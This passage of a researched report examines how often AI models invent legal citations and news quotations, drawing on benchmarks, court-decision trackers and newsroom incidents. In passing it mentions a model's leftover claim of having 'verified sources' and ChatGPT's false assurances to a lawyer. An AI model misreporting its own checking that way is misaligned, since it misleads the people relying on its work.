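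Lawyers in Japan and much of continental Europe rely more on statutes than American lawyers do, and models seem to cite statutes more accurately than precedents. Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, gave 21 essay questions from the exam to GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Each model answered every question under three kinds of prompt, for a total of 189 answers. A law graduate checked every mention of a law or precedent. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 were false (66.9%), compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of laws (14.8%). The false mentions include wrong names and numbers, and quotations that contradict the source.

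o3 produced 539 of the 676 false mentions that Choi and colleagues counted, partly because it cited far more authorities, about 29 per answer compared with six or seven for GPT-4o. GPT-4o had a much lower error rate, between 10% and 12%, but the law professors who marked the essays gave it the lowest scores, 16 to 18 out of 100. A model can keep its false citations down by citing very little, and its essay may still be bad. Adding the relevant statutes to the prompt reduced false mentions for every model. Claude 3 Opus's rate fell from 14.6% with the question alone to 5.1% with sample answers and the statutes.

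These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because they are shares of different things.

| Study | Task | Unit | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dahl and colleagues (2024) | Questions about real federal cases | Answers | At least 58% |
| Magesh and colleagues (2025) | Queries to legal research tools | Queries | 17% to 33% |
| Liu and colleagues | Drafting American court documents | Case citations | 1.23% to about 25% |
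| Choi and colleagues | Japanese bar exam essays | Mentions of precedents | 66.9% |
| Choi and colleagues | Japanese bar exam essays | Mentions of laws | 14.8% |

A model's error rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per citation or per answer. A model that gets 6.57% of its citations wrong would include at least one false citation in 29% of answers with five citations. The 29% figure would make it look similar to one of the research tools in Magesh's test, even though both figures describe the same performance.

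The tasks also differ in who chooses the case. Dahl's questions each named a case, while a model drafting a brief can choose which cases to cite, and GPT-3.5 mostly chose famous ones. Citing a real case of one's own choosing is much easier than stating what an arbitrary case decided, so the fall from 58% in 2024 to 6.57% in late 2025 does not measure progress. The decline within the ChatGPT series, from 25% to 1.23%, is much better evidence of progress because the prompts and the definition of an error stayed the same.

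### Models of late 2026

GPT-5.1 is about a year old, and the best current models very rarely invent statutes. The evidence comes from *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026), which tested 33 models on Thai law with 500 questions from real court decisions. It checked each section of law that the models cited against a collection of every dated version of every Thai statute section. It counted a citation as invented if the law did not exist or had no such section, and left out citations that the collection could not settle.

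Answering from memory, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 invented none of the 6,157 sections it cited. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon invented one of 3,692. Together with two other Gemini 4 models, they invented nine of 23,273 citations, or about one in 2,600. At that rate, a document with 30 citations would have about a 1.2% chance of containing an invented one.

Weaker models still invent many citations. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, a small model that anyone can download, invented 53.0% of the sections it cited from memory. Z.ai's GLM 5.3 Flash invented 14.9%. The choice of model now matters far more than whether it came out this year or last.

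Retrieval removed most of the remaining invented citations when the model used it. All 13 commercial models invented few or no sections when they had a tool for searching the statutes, including GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal, which had invented 11.1% from memory. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also came close to zero at about two cents a question, so the result doesn't require an expensive model. But OpenThai 2.0 Legal, which its developers had trained on Thai legal text, never called the search tool and invented 19.4% of its citations.

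The near-zero rates are a poor guide to American briefs. A country has a limited number of statutes, and their sections are numbered in order, so a model that misremembers a section number will often name another real section. A wrong volume or page number for a case is more likely to match no case, or a different one. The Japanese results also suggest that precedents are harder, since those models got them wrong more than four times as often as laws. Fable 5.1's record is therefore strong evidence that frontier models have improved at recalling law, but weaker evidence of how they would do on Liu's 92 prompts.

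A model can cite a real section of a statute and still get the law wrong for the case. One of the Thai questions concerns a woman who died without a spouse, children, parents or a named beneficiary, and whose sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2014 because the statute did not list siblings as heirs. Parliament added them in 2015. A model that relies on the current text will cite the correct section number but wrongly conclude that the sister was entitled to the money.

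Akarajaradwong and colleagues checked 156,650 Thai decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that lawmakers have since changed. When they gave 13 downloadable models the current text of a section whose rule had changed, the models cited almost the same sections as before, but their scores fell by 0.45 points out of 10.

The commercial models made mistakes even when the researchers supplied the exact sections the court had used, reaching the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers. With the search tool, Fable 5.1 scored highest, at 7.78 out of 10. Almost all of its citations existed, so a reader who checked only for fake ones would find almost nothing wrong.

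Current models also look worse on tests that reward abstention than they do by the count of invented statutes. Demir's multiple-choice test included 2026 models such as Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, on low reasoning settings. On the original questions, each of which had a right answer, the best of the six ordinary language models was correct 88.2% of the time. When some of the right answers were removed, every model's accuracy fell by between 10 and 19 percentage points. In one question, a court cites *In re Bernal* after declining to create a remedy that looks better in hindsight. All six ordinary language models chose the substitute holding, which was about claims raised too late. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) found that some models marked unsupported claims about a decision as supported even when they had the full opinion.

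### News questions

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, is the main measurement for news. It tested how well assistants answer questions about current events, which is a different task from writing a news article. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages. The study put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

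The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the organisers did not choose them to trip up the assistants. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the participating broadcaster's reports where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. An accuracy issue counted as "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader.

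They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, and an issue of any size in 81%. The 45% includes answers with problems other than false claims. Significant problems with accuracy, including quotations, affected 20% of answers, while sourcing problems affected 31% and missing context 14%. A sourcing problem could be a link that does not support the claim, or no source at all, so the claim might still be true.

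| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini's sourcing problems account for much of the overall rate, which would have been about 34% without Gemini. The four models had similar rates of accuracy problems, from 18% to 22%.

Many factual errors were outdated information rather than inventions. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope in late May, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot did so in an answer that also gave the date of his death. Other answers misstated the law. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czechia prohibits surrogacy, but Czech law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it.

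Assistants had the most trouble with numbers that kept changing and with disputed judgements. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 48% of answers on whether Trump was starting a trade war and 47% of those on the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, but in 9% of those on how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had significant problems with its accuracy. The rate was 20% for Gemini and 4% for Copilot, which quoted least. One answer from Perplexity, about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham, contained three bad quotations. Two appear to be invented, and the third changed a union leader's "savage pay cuts" to "drastic pay reductions" and "no mitigation" to "without any compensation".

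Across 3,113 questions, including some that broadcasters added themselves, the assistants refused to answer only 17 times, or about 0.5%. The EBU and BBC cite a similar finding by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. In its tests, chatbots declined to answer 31% of the time in August 2024 and never in August 2025, after they had adopted live web search. The rate of false information nearly doubled over the same period.

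The broadcasters have an interest in the result because assistants compete with them for readers, and their own journalists did the grading. Hiding the assistants' names would not remove a general dislike of AI answers. But the project teams checked that every significant issue had clear evidence, and the examples above are clear errors. Broadcasters that normally block the assistants from reading their sites also lifted the blocks during the test, which favoured the assistants.

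The BBC had run a smaller test of the same four assistants in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. Among answers to the BBC's own prompts, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237, too large a drop to be due to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could well be due to chance, and ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on this measure. The first round used some paid versions and the second only free ones, which should have made the second round look worse. But the organisers chose the second round's questions further in advance, so fewer concerned developing stories, the hardest kind, which should have made it look better.

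The 45% figure describes products that are now about 18 months old, and OpenAI had already moved free ChatGPT users from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by October 2025. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the figure in July 2026, with no newer round of the study. It also reports that 10% of people in a Reuters Institute survey now use chatbots for news, up from 7% the previous year (EBU, 2025). If each person asks about as many questions as before, the share of answers with a significant issue would have to fall from 45% to about 32% to keep the number of such answers from growing.

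## How false citations reach the courts

The fullest record of how many invented citations reach judges is a public list of court decisions that Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, has kept since April 2025. Tests of language models measure only how often the models invent citations. The count of more than 2,000 decisions that Hicks cites comes from Charlotin's list. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that Charlotin started the list after he noticed how little data existed on hallucinations in law. Charlotin finds decisions through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. Each entry gives the court, the date, the type of party, the kinds of error, the outcome and the AI tool, if anyone named it.

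### What the list includes

Charlotin sets two conditions for including a decision in *AI Hallucination Cases*. The court must discuss the use of AI, "whether established or merely alleged", more than in passing. It must also find or imply that a party relied on hallucinated material, so an opponent's accusation is not enough. He makes exceptions for some decisions in which someone alleged AI use but the court did not confirm it, and calls this "a judgment call on my part". He doesn't try to list every fake citation or every use of AI in court.

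These rules leave Charlotin some discretion. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal judge in Kansas warned a self-represented litigant in January 2026 without establishing that the brief contained a hallucination. Charlotin listed the case after Pelaikan, a citation checker he built, flagged at least two hallucinations in the brief. He was probably right, but the court made no such finding. A Brazilian entry from April 2023 fits the rules even more loosely. A lawyer sent the electoral court a "fable" co-written with ChatGPT, and the court fined the lawyer for bad faith, but the entry lists no invented case.

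The total is the number of decisions, not of incidents or people at fault. For example, *That Xiong v. Minga Wofford*, a California case, has one entry from January 2026 and another from May. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not the number of sanctioned lawyers either. A few entries are mistakes. For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn downloaded 117 entries on American lawyers in October 2025 and dropped three, because two concerned people without lawyers and one was a duplicate. An error rate below 3% does not change the general picture.

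American decisions made up 1,492 of the list's 2,184 entries, or 68%, on 12 October 2026, according to Vaquill, a company that sells access to American legal data. Charlotin told Robert that his American coverage is particularly strong because court information is more accessible in the United States. A similar bias probably exists within the country. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* reports about 720 federal and 340 state cases in mid-2026, although state courts hear far more cases than federal ones. The main reason is probably that federal records are easier to search.

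### Growth, and a possible decline

The first entries are slightly older than the Mata ruling. In May 2023 an appeal court in Western Australia found that a man without a lawyer had cited fictitious authorities, and thought a program such as ChatGPT might have helped him. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in 2026 by mid-October.

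| Date | Decisions on the list |
|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | about 712 |
| Late January 2026 | 979 |
| Early May 2026 | 1,398 |
| Late May 2026 | 1,522 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| Later in October 2026 | 2,203 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

About 90% of the first 712 cases dated from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. The total then more than tripled in eleven months, but the quarterly counts fell during 2026. Charlotin logged 462 cases for the first quarter, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth by late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end at about 200.

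Some of this decline comes from delays in finding decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, but the list grew by 1,622 after late December 2025. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, as they seem to be, about 230 of the additions were older decisions that Charlotin found late. He also revises recent quarters upwards. In May 2026 he described a plateau of "around 350, 400 decisions a quarter" in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, but by November his figure for the first quarter was 462, about 15% above the top of that range. A similar revision would raise the third quarter from 376 to about 434, level with the second.

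The fourth-quarter slowdown is harder to explain by delay alone. Charlotin added about five decisions a day between late May and 10 October, and between three and four a day from then until late November. That could mean fewer decisions or less time spent searching. The rapid growth of 2025 has clearly ended, but a real fall can't be confirmed until the late decisions come in.

Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, which is plausible because the best models of late 2026 almost never invent a statute. He also told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." This remark is more credible because he offers demonstrations of his citation checker to readers of the list, and so would benefit if people thought the problem was large.

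### Who files them

Most of the American filers had no lawyer. The data Pfefferkorn downloaded in October 2025 contained 160 cases involving self-represented litigants and 114 involving lawyers, so 58% were self-represented. A year later, when the list had grown about fivefold, Vaquill counted 885 and 587, or 60%.

Self-represented litigants probably make up a larger share of Charlotin's list than of court cases overall. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) found from administrative records that these litigants brought 16.8% of federal civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding cases by prisoners, up from a long-term average of 11%. The comparison is loose because Charlotin's list also includes state, criminal and prisoners' cases. It also can't show whether self-represented litigants check citations less or use AI more.

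Pfefferkorn's study covers only lawyers, in 114 cases from June 2023 to early October 2025. For each case, Pfefferkorn read the court's order, identified the lawyers at fault and looked up the size of their firms. Some cases involved more than one firm. Of the 129 firms in total, 90% were solo practices or had 25 lawyers or fewer.

| Size of practice | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | 65 | 50% |
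| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26 to 100 | 4 | 3% |
| 101 to 700 | 5 | 4% |
| More than 1,000 | 2 | 2% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

The 90% figure does not establish that small firms are more careless. Most American practices are small, and Pfefferkorn does not compare the figure with their share of all court filings. If small practices wrote 80% of the briefs in the kinds of case on the list, they would be only modestly overrepresented. Large firms may also catch more errors before filing, or correct them quietly enough that no judge writes about them.

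Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 31%. The rest were in matters such as bankruptcy and probate, where the parties aren't easily classed as plaintiffs or defendants. Firm size may account for part of this gap, since individuals who sue often hire small practices and the companies they sue often hire larger ones.

The orders named an AI tool in only 34 of the 114 cases, and ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those 34. By October 2026, 117 of the 587 American lawyer entries named a tool, and about 57 of those mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model. ChatGPT's share of the entries that name a tool has stayed at about half, while the share of all entries that name one has fallen from 30% to 20%. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that filers of hallucinated material most often used chatbots. That is probably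 right, but nobody outside the firm knows what most of the listed lawyers used.

The cases are mostly ordinary. Among the lawyer entries, Vaquill found 135 contract disputes, 76 personal injury and similar claims, 68 civil rights cases and 61 employment cases. Vaquill did not look at firm size, so it is unclear whether large firms now make up more of the list than they did in Pfefferkorn's sample.

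### People without lawyers and small practices

A person without a lawyer can ask a chatbot for a legal document and file the answer. In January 2026 a federal court in Michigan refused to consider a "Legal Analysis Report" that a self-represented litigant had produced with ChatGPT-4o, because it contained fictitious citations and misstated the law. Pfefferkorn points to cost, since most Americans can't afford a lawyer and so depend on free or cheap tools. As a result, nobody with legal training reads the document before the court does.

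In a solo practice, the lawyer who drafts the brief may also be the only person available to check it. Pfefferkorn draws on lawyers' explanations collected by the news site 404 Media, which describe heavy caseloads, poor health, caring for relatives and misplaced trust in co-counsel or junior staff. One family-court lawyer in the sample had false citations in four cases within 30 days. Five lawyers appeared more than once, all from solo or small practices. Some of the repeat errors may have been in filings the lawyer had already submitted when the first error came to light.

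Other lawyers say they did not understand the tool. A New Mexico defence lawyer used ChatGPT to summarise a murder trial when he took on the appeal, and his brief described testimony from witnesses who did not exist. As Scarcella (2026) reports in *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal*, he said he had not realised how far AI could "hallucinate" facts, and called the error an honest mistake. The state's supreme court fined him and found that he lacked remorse. He took the case in 2025, two years after Mata, so ignorance is a weaker excuse than it was for Schwartz. A search for fake cases would have missed this error, which could be found only by reading the trial record.

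Some lawyers cite invented cases again after learning that they have done so, which ignorance does not explain. Scientific American describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited an invented precedent and promised that it wouldn't happen again. According to one justice, he then cited "nonexistent cases at the end of the very next sentence".

The same article describes experiments that may help explain this. Researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics. The students then checked its summaries significantly more often, but not its mathematics. Some said they trusted AI with mathematics, and some said the time limit had reduced their checking. In another experiment, at the Wharton School, feedback on each answer and cash for correct ones reduced but did not eliminate people's reliance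 on faulty AI. Students in a laboratory have much less to lose than lawyers, but the time limit is reasonably similar to a filing deadline.

Lawyers facing discipline also have reasons to give misleading accounts. Vaquill cites a Colorado lawyer who discovered the fake cases before a hearing, did not tell the court, and falsely blamed a legal intern. False citations can also be part of generally bad work. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports on a Cleveland lawyer who was dishonest about four invented cases, but who had also neglected clients and made other false statements to courts, which a better chatbot would not have prevented.

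### Large firms and legal research products

Large firms have more people to check a brief, but they sometimes file false citations too. Sullivan and Cromwell, a leading New York firm, had an AI policy and a second review of filings, but in April 2026 neither kept false citations out of court. Pfefferkorn's earlier sample includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers, K&L Gates and Morgan & Morgan.

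A second review helps only if the second reader also checks the citations. Suppose two readers would each miss a fifth of the false citations when opening the cited cases. If both open the cases and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of the false citations get past them. If the second reader assumes that the first has opened the cases, and reads only for argument and style, 20% get through. LoDuca read the Mata brief this way. Pfefferkorn's sample also includes briefs that one firm drafted and another filed, where each firm can easily assume that the other checked the citations.

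Some lawyers used a product made for legal research. In *Farris*, which the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit decided on 3 April 2026, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, an AI tool from the company that owns Westlaw. According to Vaquill, the court warned that even a tool from a reputable legal technology company can produce such errors. In May 2026, Charlotin listed two cases that name Fastcase, another research product, and one of them also names Google's AI. Of the 117 American lawyer entries that name a tool, between 30 and 40 mention a product sold to lawyers.

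The product named in an entry may not have invented the case. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a lawyer listed two legal research services among the sources for a brief, and the court did not determine which source had produced the errors. A lawyer in trouble may also prefer to name a respected product, because relying on one sounds more reasonable than relying on a free chatbot. Still, tests have found hallucinations in such products, so some of these accounts are very likely true.

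### The Crown Prosecution Service

In a British case, the false citation was in a prosecutor's written reasons for continuing a case against a child. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, had decided to charge a boy over an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. His solicitors asked for a review. On 21 April 2026 a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case, citing *R v J* [2024] EWCA Crim 3529 three times in the reasons. A more senior prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The CPS disclosed the document only on 7 October, shortly before a High Court hearing on the boy's challenge, and his lawyers then discovered that *R v J* does not exist.

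The prosecutor explained in a witness statement that the citation should have been to *R v JTB*, a real 2009 House of Lords decision. The boy's lawyers replied that the legal propositions in the document were not in that case either. *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reports that the judges called the episode "unsatisfactory". They held that it made no difference, because they had examined the disputed principles themselves and rejected the criticisms of them (*R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* [2026] EWHC 2778 (Admin)).

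The judges did not say how the citation arose and did not mention AI. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) attributes the AI explanation to the Guardian, which understood that an internet search had returned an AI summary containing the fictional case. The CPS confirmed only that the error came from online legal research, and said it had a strict AI policy with human checks for accuracy. If the Guardian is right, the prosecutor may not have chosen to use AI. Search engines now place AI answers above ordinary results, and someone who sees this as a web search may not think an AI policy applies.

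In an earlier extradition case, where the CPS did admit that AI was involved, its grounds of opposition cited two false authorities, which a junior barrister then copied into a second document. Legal Futures' *CPS admits putting hallucinated cases before High Court* reports that the court had the citations before it when it considered whether to allow the appeal, and that nobody noticed them. The barrister later raised questions internally, shortly before the other side raised its own. The next filing omitted the two authorities without explaining that they were false. According to the Law Gazette, the CPS later apologised and told the court that it had not meant to mislead anyone.

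### British counts

Two British counts differ widely because they cover different things. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by the barrister Matthew Lee, had reached 100 confirmed, suspected and disputed cases across the United Kingdom by 28 October 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 affected cases in 2026 alone.

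The Bureau also counted problems other than false citations. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) describes a police officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would make a judge weep. In another case, a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on an invented ruling that AI had attributed to a senior judge.

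The people involved are much the same as in America. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that most of the year's cases came from people representing themselves, often in employment tribunals. Lee told the newspaper that his count may be the "tip of the iceberg", because many lower courts never publish their decisions.

### What the counts can measure

All these lists depend on someone noticing the error and a court writing about it. For Charlotin's list, the relationship is roughly

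decisions listed = filings × share that use AI × share of those with an uncaught error × share that a court notices and writes about × share that Charlotin finds

Between the first and third quarters of 2026, the number of decisions listed fell by about 19%. If AI use in filings grew by 20% over the same period and nothing else changed, the share of those filings with an uncaught error must have fallen by about 32%. But if judges grew tired of the subject and stopped writing about one such error in five, the number of decisions would have fallen by almost the same amount without any improvement in the filings. The quarterly figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

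Courts are also more likely to notice some errors than others. *Justices ask lawyer about 'significant errors' in AI filing* (Dickerson, 2026) describes West Virginia's highest court questioning a lawyer about "fabricated" syllabus points. Syllabus points are numbered statements of law that the court issues with its own decisions, so its judges will probably recognise an invented one. They are much less likely to notice when a real but obscure case does not support the argument. If better models replace the first kind of error with the second, the number of recorded errors will fall faster than the actual number.

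Shah and Levy's records cover more than 4.5 million federal civil cases over about 21 years, or roughly 210,000 a year. About 16.8% of these, or 35,000 a year, involve a self-represented litigant. Charlotin's 885 American entries for such litigants come from every kind of court and span more than three years, but they equal only about 2.5% of that one-year federal figure. This supports his view that there are not that many known cases, but the comparison doesn't account for errors that nobody noticed.

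It is hard to estimate how many filings use AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* studied complaints, the documents that open lawsuits, from county courts in several American states. It reports that over a third of the 2026 complaints it examined from Santa Clara, California, showed signs of AI help, compared with almost none of those from 2022. But one AI detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which makes AI use harder to detect.

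To get a steadier estimate, the researchers built a test set called PhantomDocket from filings on Charlotin's list and comparison documents. They then estimated what share of new complaints are closer to the hallucinated filings than to filings from before ChatGPT. They describe the result as conservative. It could well miss lawyers who rewrite a model's draft and check its citations, since their filings will look less like those on the list.

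Shah and Levy used Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the benchmark they cite for Pangram's accuracy included no legal text. It also cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged the work of non-native English speakers. These criticisms affect how much of the rise in self-represented cases Shah and Levy can attribute to AI, but not the rise itself, which is measured from court records.

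### Whether AI was the cause

The Stanford researchers treat AI use as known in the hallucinated filings because the mistakes are so bad. A Nebraska case is a reason for some caution about that inference. In *State v. Smith*, 322 Neb. 892, which the state's supreme court decided on 4 December 2026, a brief in a criminal appeal cited two cases that do not exist. The lawyer admitted this and said she had checked too little. She could not explain where the cases came from, but said that "no generative artificial intelligence was used to write" that part of the brief. The court removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, and referred her to its disciplinary counsel. It did not decide how the citations had arisen, since lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI.

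Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the website newswire.nz found a problem in an incident tracker from the company Axis Intelligence, which listed the case among 48 supposedly documented AI failures. The entry accurately reported the lawyer's denial but still named generative AI as the system involved. As Newsroom America also points out, the denial does not prove that no AI was involved. It covers only the writing of the passage, and a person can write every word and still take a citation from an AI answer in a web search or from someone else's document. Nothing on record establishes that this happened in Nebraska.

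Charlotin's list also relies on inference. The tool field reads "Implied" in 321 of the 587 American lawyer entries, or 55%, and "Unidentified" in another 145. The inference is usually sound, because briefs with six nonexistent but plausibly cited cases were extremely rare before 2023, and hardly anyone would take the trouble to invent them by hand. A single false citation is weaker evidence of AI use, because people also misremember names and miscopy numbers.

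The inference that a nonexistent case came from AI also gets weaker as models improve. Suppose that lawyers use AI for 10,000 of 30,000 briefs, that 2% of those briefs cite a nonexistent case, and that 0.05% of the other 20,000 do so through human error. AI would then account for 200 bad briefs and people for 10, so a judge who always blamed AI would be right about 95% of the time. If better models cut the 2% to 0.1%, there would be 10 of each, and the same judge would be right half the time. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the rate of human error.

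## How false AI-written material reaches published news

A newspaper that withdraws a story usually has to explain what happened to its readers, whereas a court can penalise a lawyer for citing a fake case without finding out where it came from. As a result, there is often a better record of how false AI-written material gets into the news than of how it gets into court filings. But news organisations have reputations to protect, and some of their explanations conflict with other accounts.

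*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is a running list of these incidents, kept for the trade publication Press Gazette. It had 33 entries by mid-October 2026, the oldest from January 2023. The main problem in only about a quarter of them was that a publication printed a model's mistake as fact.

| Main problem | Entries |
|---|---|
| Invented or impersonated authors, experts or sources | 14 |
| False statements or quotations from a model | 8 |
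| Undisclosed or unauthorised AI writing, with no known error | 4 |
| A chatbot's reply left in the text | 3 |
| Misleading AI-edited images | 2 |
| Copied text or a wrong byline | 2 |

Sorting the entries takes some judgement because a few would fit in two rows. For example, a freelancer who deceives editors about who she is may also send them invented quotations.

### Publisher-run writing

In November 2022, the personal finance team at the technology site CNET began testing an in-house AI engine to draft basic explainers. Editors generated an outline for each story, then expanded and edited the draft before publishing it. They published 77 stories this way, about 1% of the site's output over the period. After someone pointed out factual errors in one story, the team audited all 77 and corrected 41.

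That figure probably overstates how bad the stories were. CNET's editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, wrote that a "small number" needed substantial correction, and that several others had minor problems such as incomplete company names, transposed numbers and vague language, though transposed numbers may not be minor in a story about interest rates. It is more worrying that editors had already worked on every draft. They missed something worth correcting in more than half the stories, and found most of it only when they deliberately looked for problems.

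In May 2025 the Danish newspaper Politiken printed a fact box beside a feature about an author, with false claims about his prizes and his books. Politiken had a tool designed to avoid such errors by building fact boxes from the paper's own archive. According to Tobitt, however, editor-in-chief Amalie Kestler told the magazine Journalisten that this fact box came from a search in an open AI tool, and that nobody had checked the result. Politiken's published correction instead connects the errors with tests of new tools based on the archive, so a reader would probably blame the archive tool. According to both accounts, the required human check failed.

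Errors can also get past human review. The American newspaper company McClatchy has a "Content Scaling Agent", which rewrites its reporters' stories for different audiences. The company told staff that the tool does not "add, change, or invent facts". *Erroneous AI* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) describes how the Sacramento Bee used it in April 2026 on a story about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, who has since resigned from Congress. One sentence in the new version mixed up the experiences of different women who had accused him. The original reporters reviewed that version and missed the mistake. Knowing what each woman had told them may have made it easier to read the sentence as they expected it to be.

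A McClatchy executive gave a milder account, calling the review normal and the article factual, and saying the later change clarified which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The paper removed the line without printing a correction. If CJR is right, the tool may have produced a false sentence without inventing any details, by attaching a true detail to the wrong person.

Some AI products publish text before an editor can check it. Politico offered paying subscribers a tool that generated reports on demand from its journalism. *Politico’s AI tool spits out made-up slop, union says* (Tani, 2025) reports staff complaints that the tool had described lobbying by a fictional guild of basket weavers. The journalists challenged the tool, along with automatic live summaries from the 2024 Democratic convention, in arbitration and won (Ponsford, 2025, *Politico journalists fight back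 over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’*). The Daily Beast used AI more cautiously, for 150-word summaries of news stories with safeguards in place, but an error still got through (Arana, 2026, *The Daily Beast's AI Could Crack Jokes. It Couldn't Check Facts*).

By 2026, some entire sites relied mostly on AI. In *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, Waugh (2026) found that the business site published at least 52 articles under one byline on 8 October. Waugh estimated that the writer produced around 20,000 words a day, mostly by rewriting other outlets' stories. A person working ten hours without a break would have less than 12 minutes for each of those 52 articles, including reading the original, which leaves little time to find errors. Waugh does not report how many errors the articles contained.

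The network Brown Brothers Media went further and gave its AI-written articles invented bylines. Its owner has admitted that many of its authors before May 2026 were not real people. The news site Futurism found that an April article on the network's site Space Daily began with a model's leftover remark, "Now I have all the verified sources I need." Anyone who had read the first sentence would have deleted it. Like ChatGPT's assurances to Schwartz, the remark is poor evidence that the sources were checked.

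A label saying that editors have reviewed an article may not prove that they did. In 2025 the Belgian broadcaster VRT found invented journalists on the Belgian sites of Elle and Marie Claire. An executive at the publisher, Ventures Media, said this was a test of articles "entirely created by AI" that editors had not reviewed. The same articles later carried a notice saying that the editorial team had reviewed and edited them. The editors may have done this later, but readers can't tell.

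### When a summary becomes a quotation

Reporters mostly use AI for smaller jobs than writing whole articles. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of research on AI in journalism, lists summarising documents and answering questions about them among the dominant newsroom uses. As explained earlier, models easily turn a summary into what looks like a quotation. Four cases from 2026 show how a professional journalist can miss the error.

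On 14 April the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, leader of Canada's Conservatives, on members of parliament who had left his party for the governing Liberals. In a March speech, he had supposedly called them "turncoats" and told them to resign that night and run again. *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026) reports a Times spokesperson's explanation that the reporter had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with a summary of his views that looked like a transcript. The reporter, who was the paper's Canada bureau chief, did not check the quotation against the video.

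On 15 April, a reader told the New York Times reporter on the social network Bluesky that she had looked up Pierre Poilievre's March speeches and couldn't find the remark attributed to him. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, and its spokesperson said the correction was delayed because the reporter doesn't use Bluesky regularly. By then the quotation had also appeared in print, on page A7, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. The Times added in its full editors' note, reproduced in Willison (2026), that Poilievre had not called the defectors "turncoats" in the April speech the article now quotes. In that speech he argued that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties, so the false quotation changed his proposal as well as his tone.

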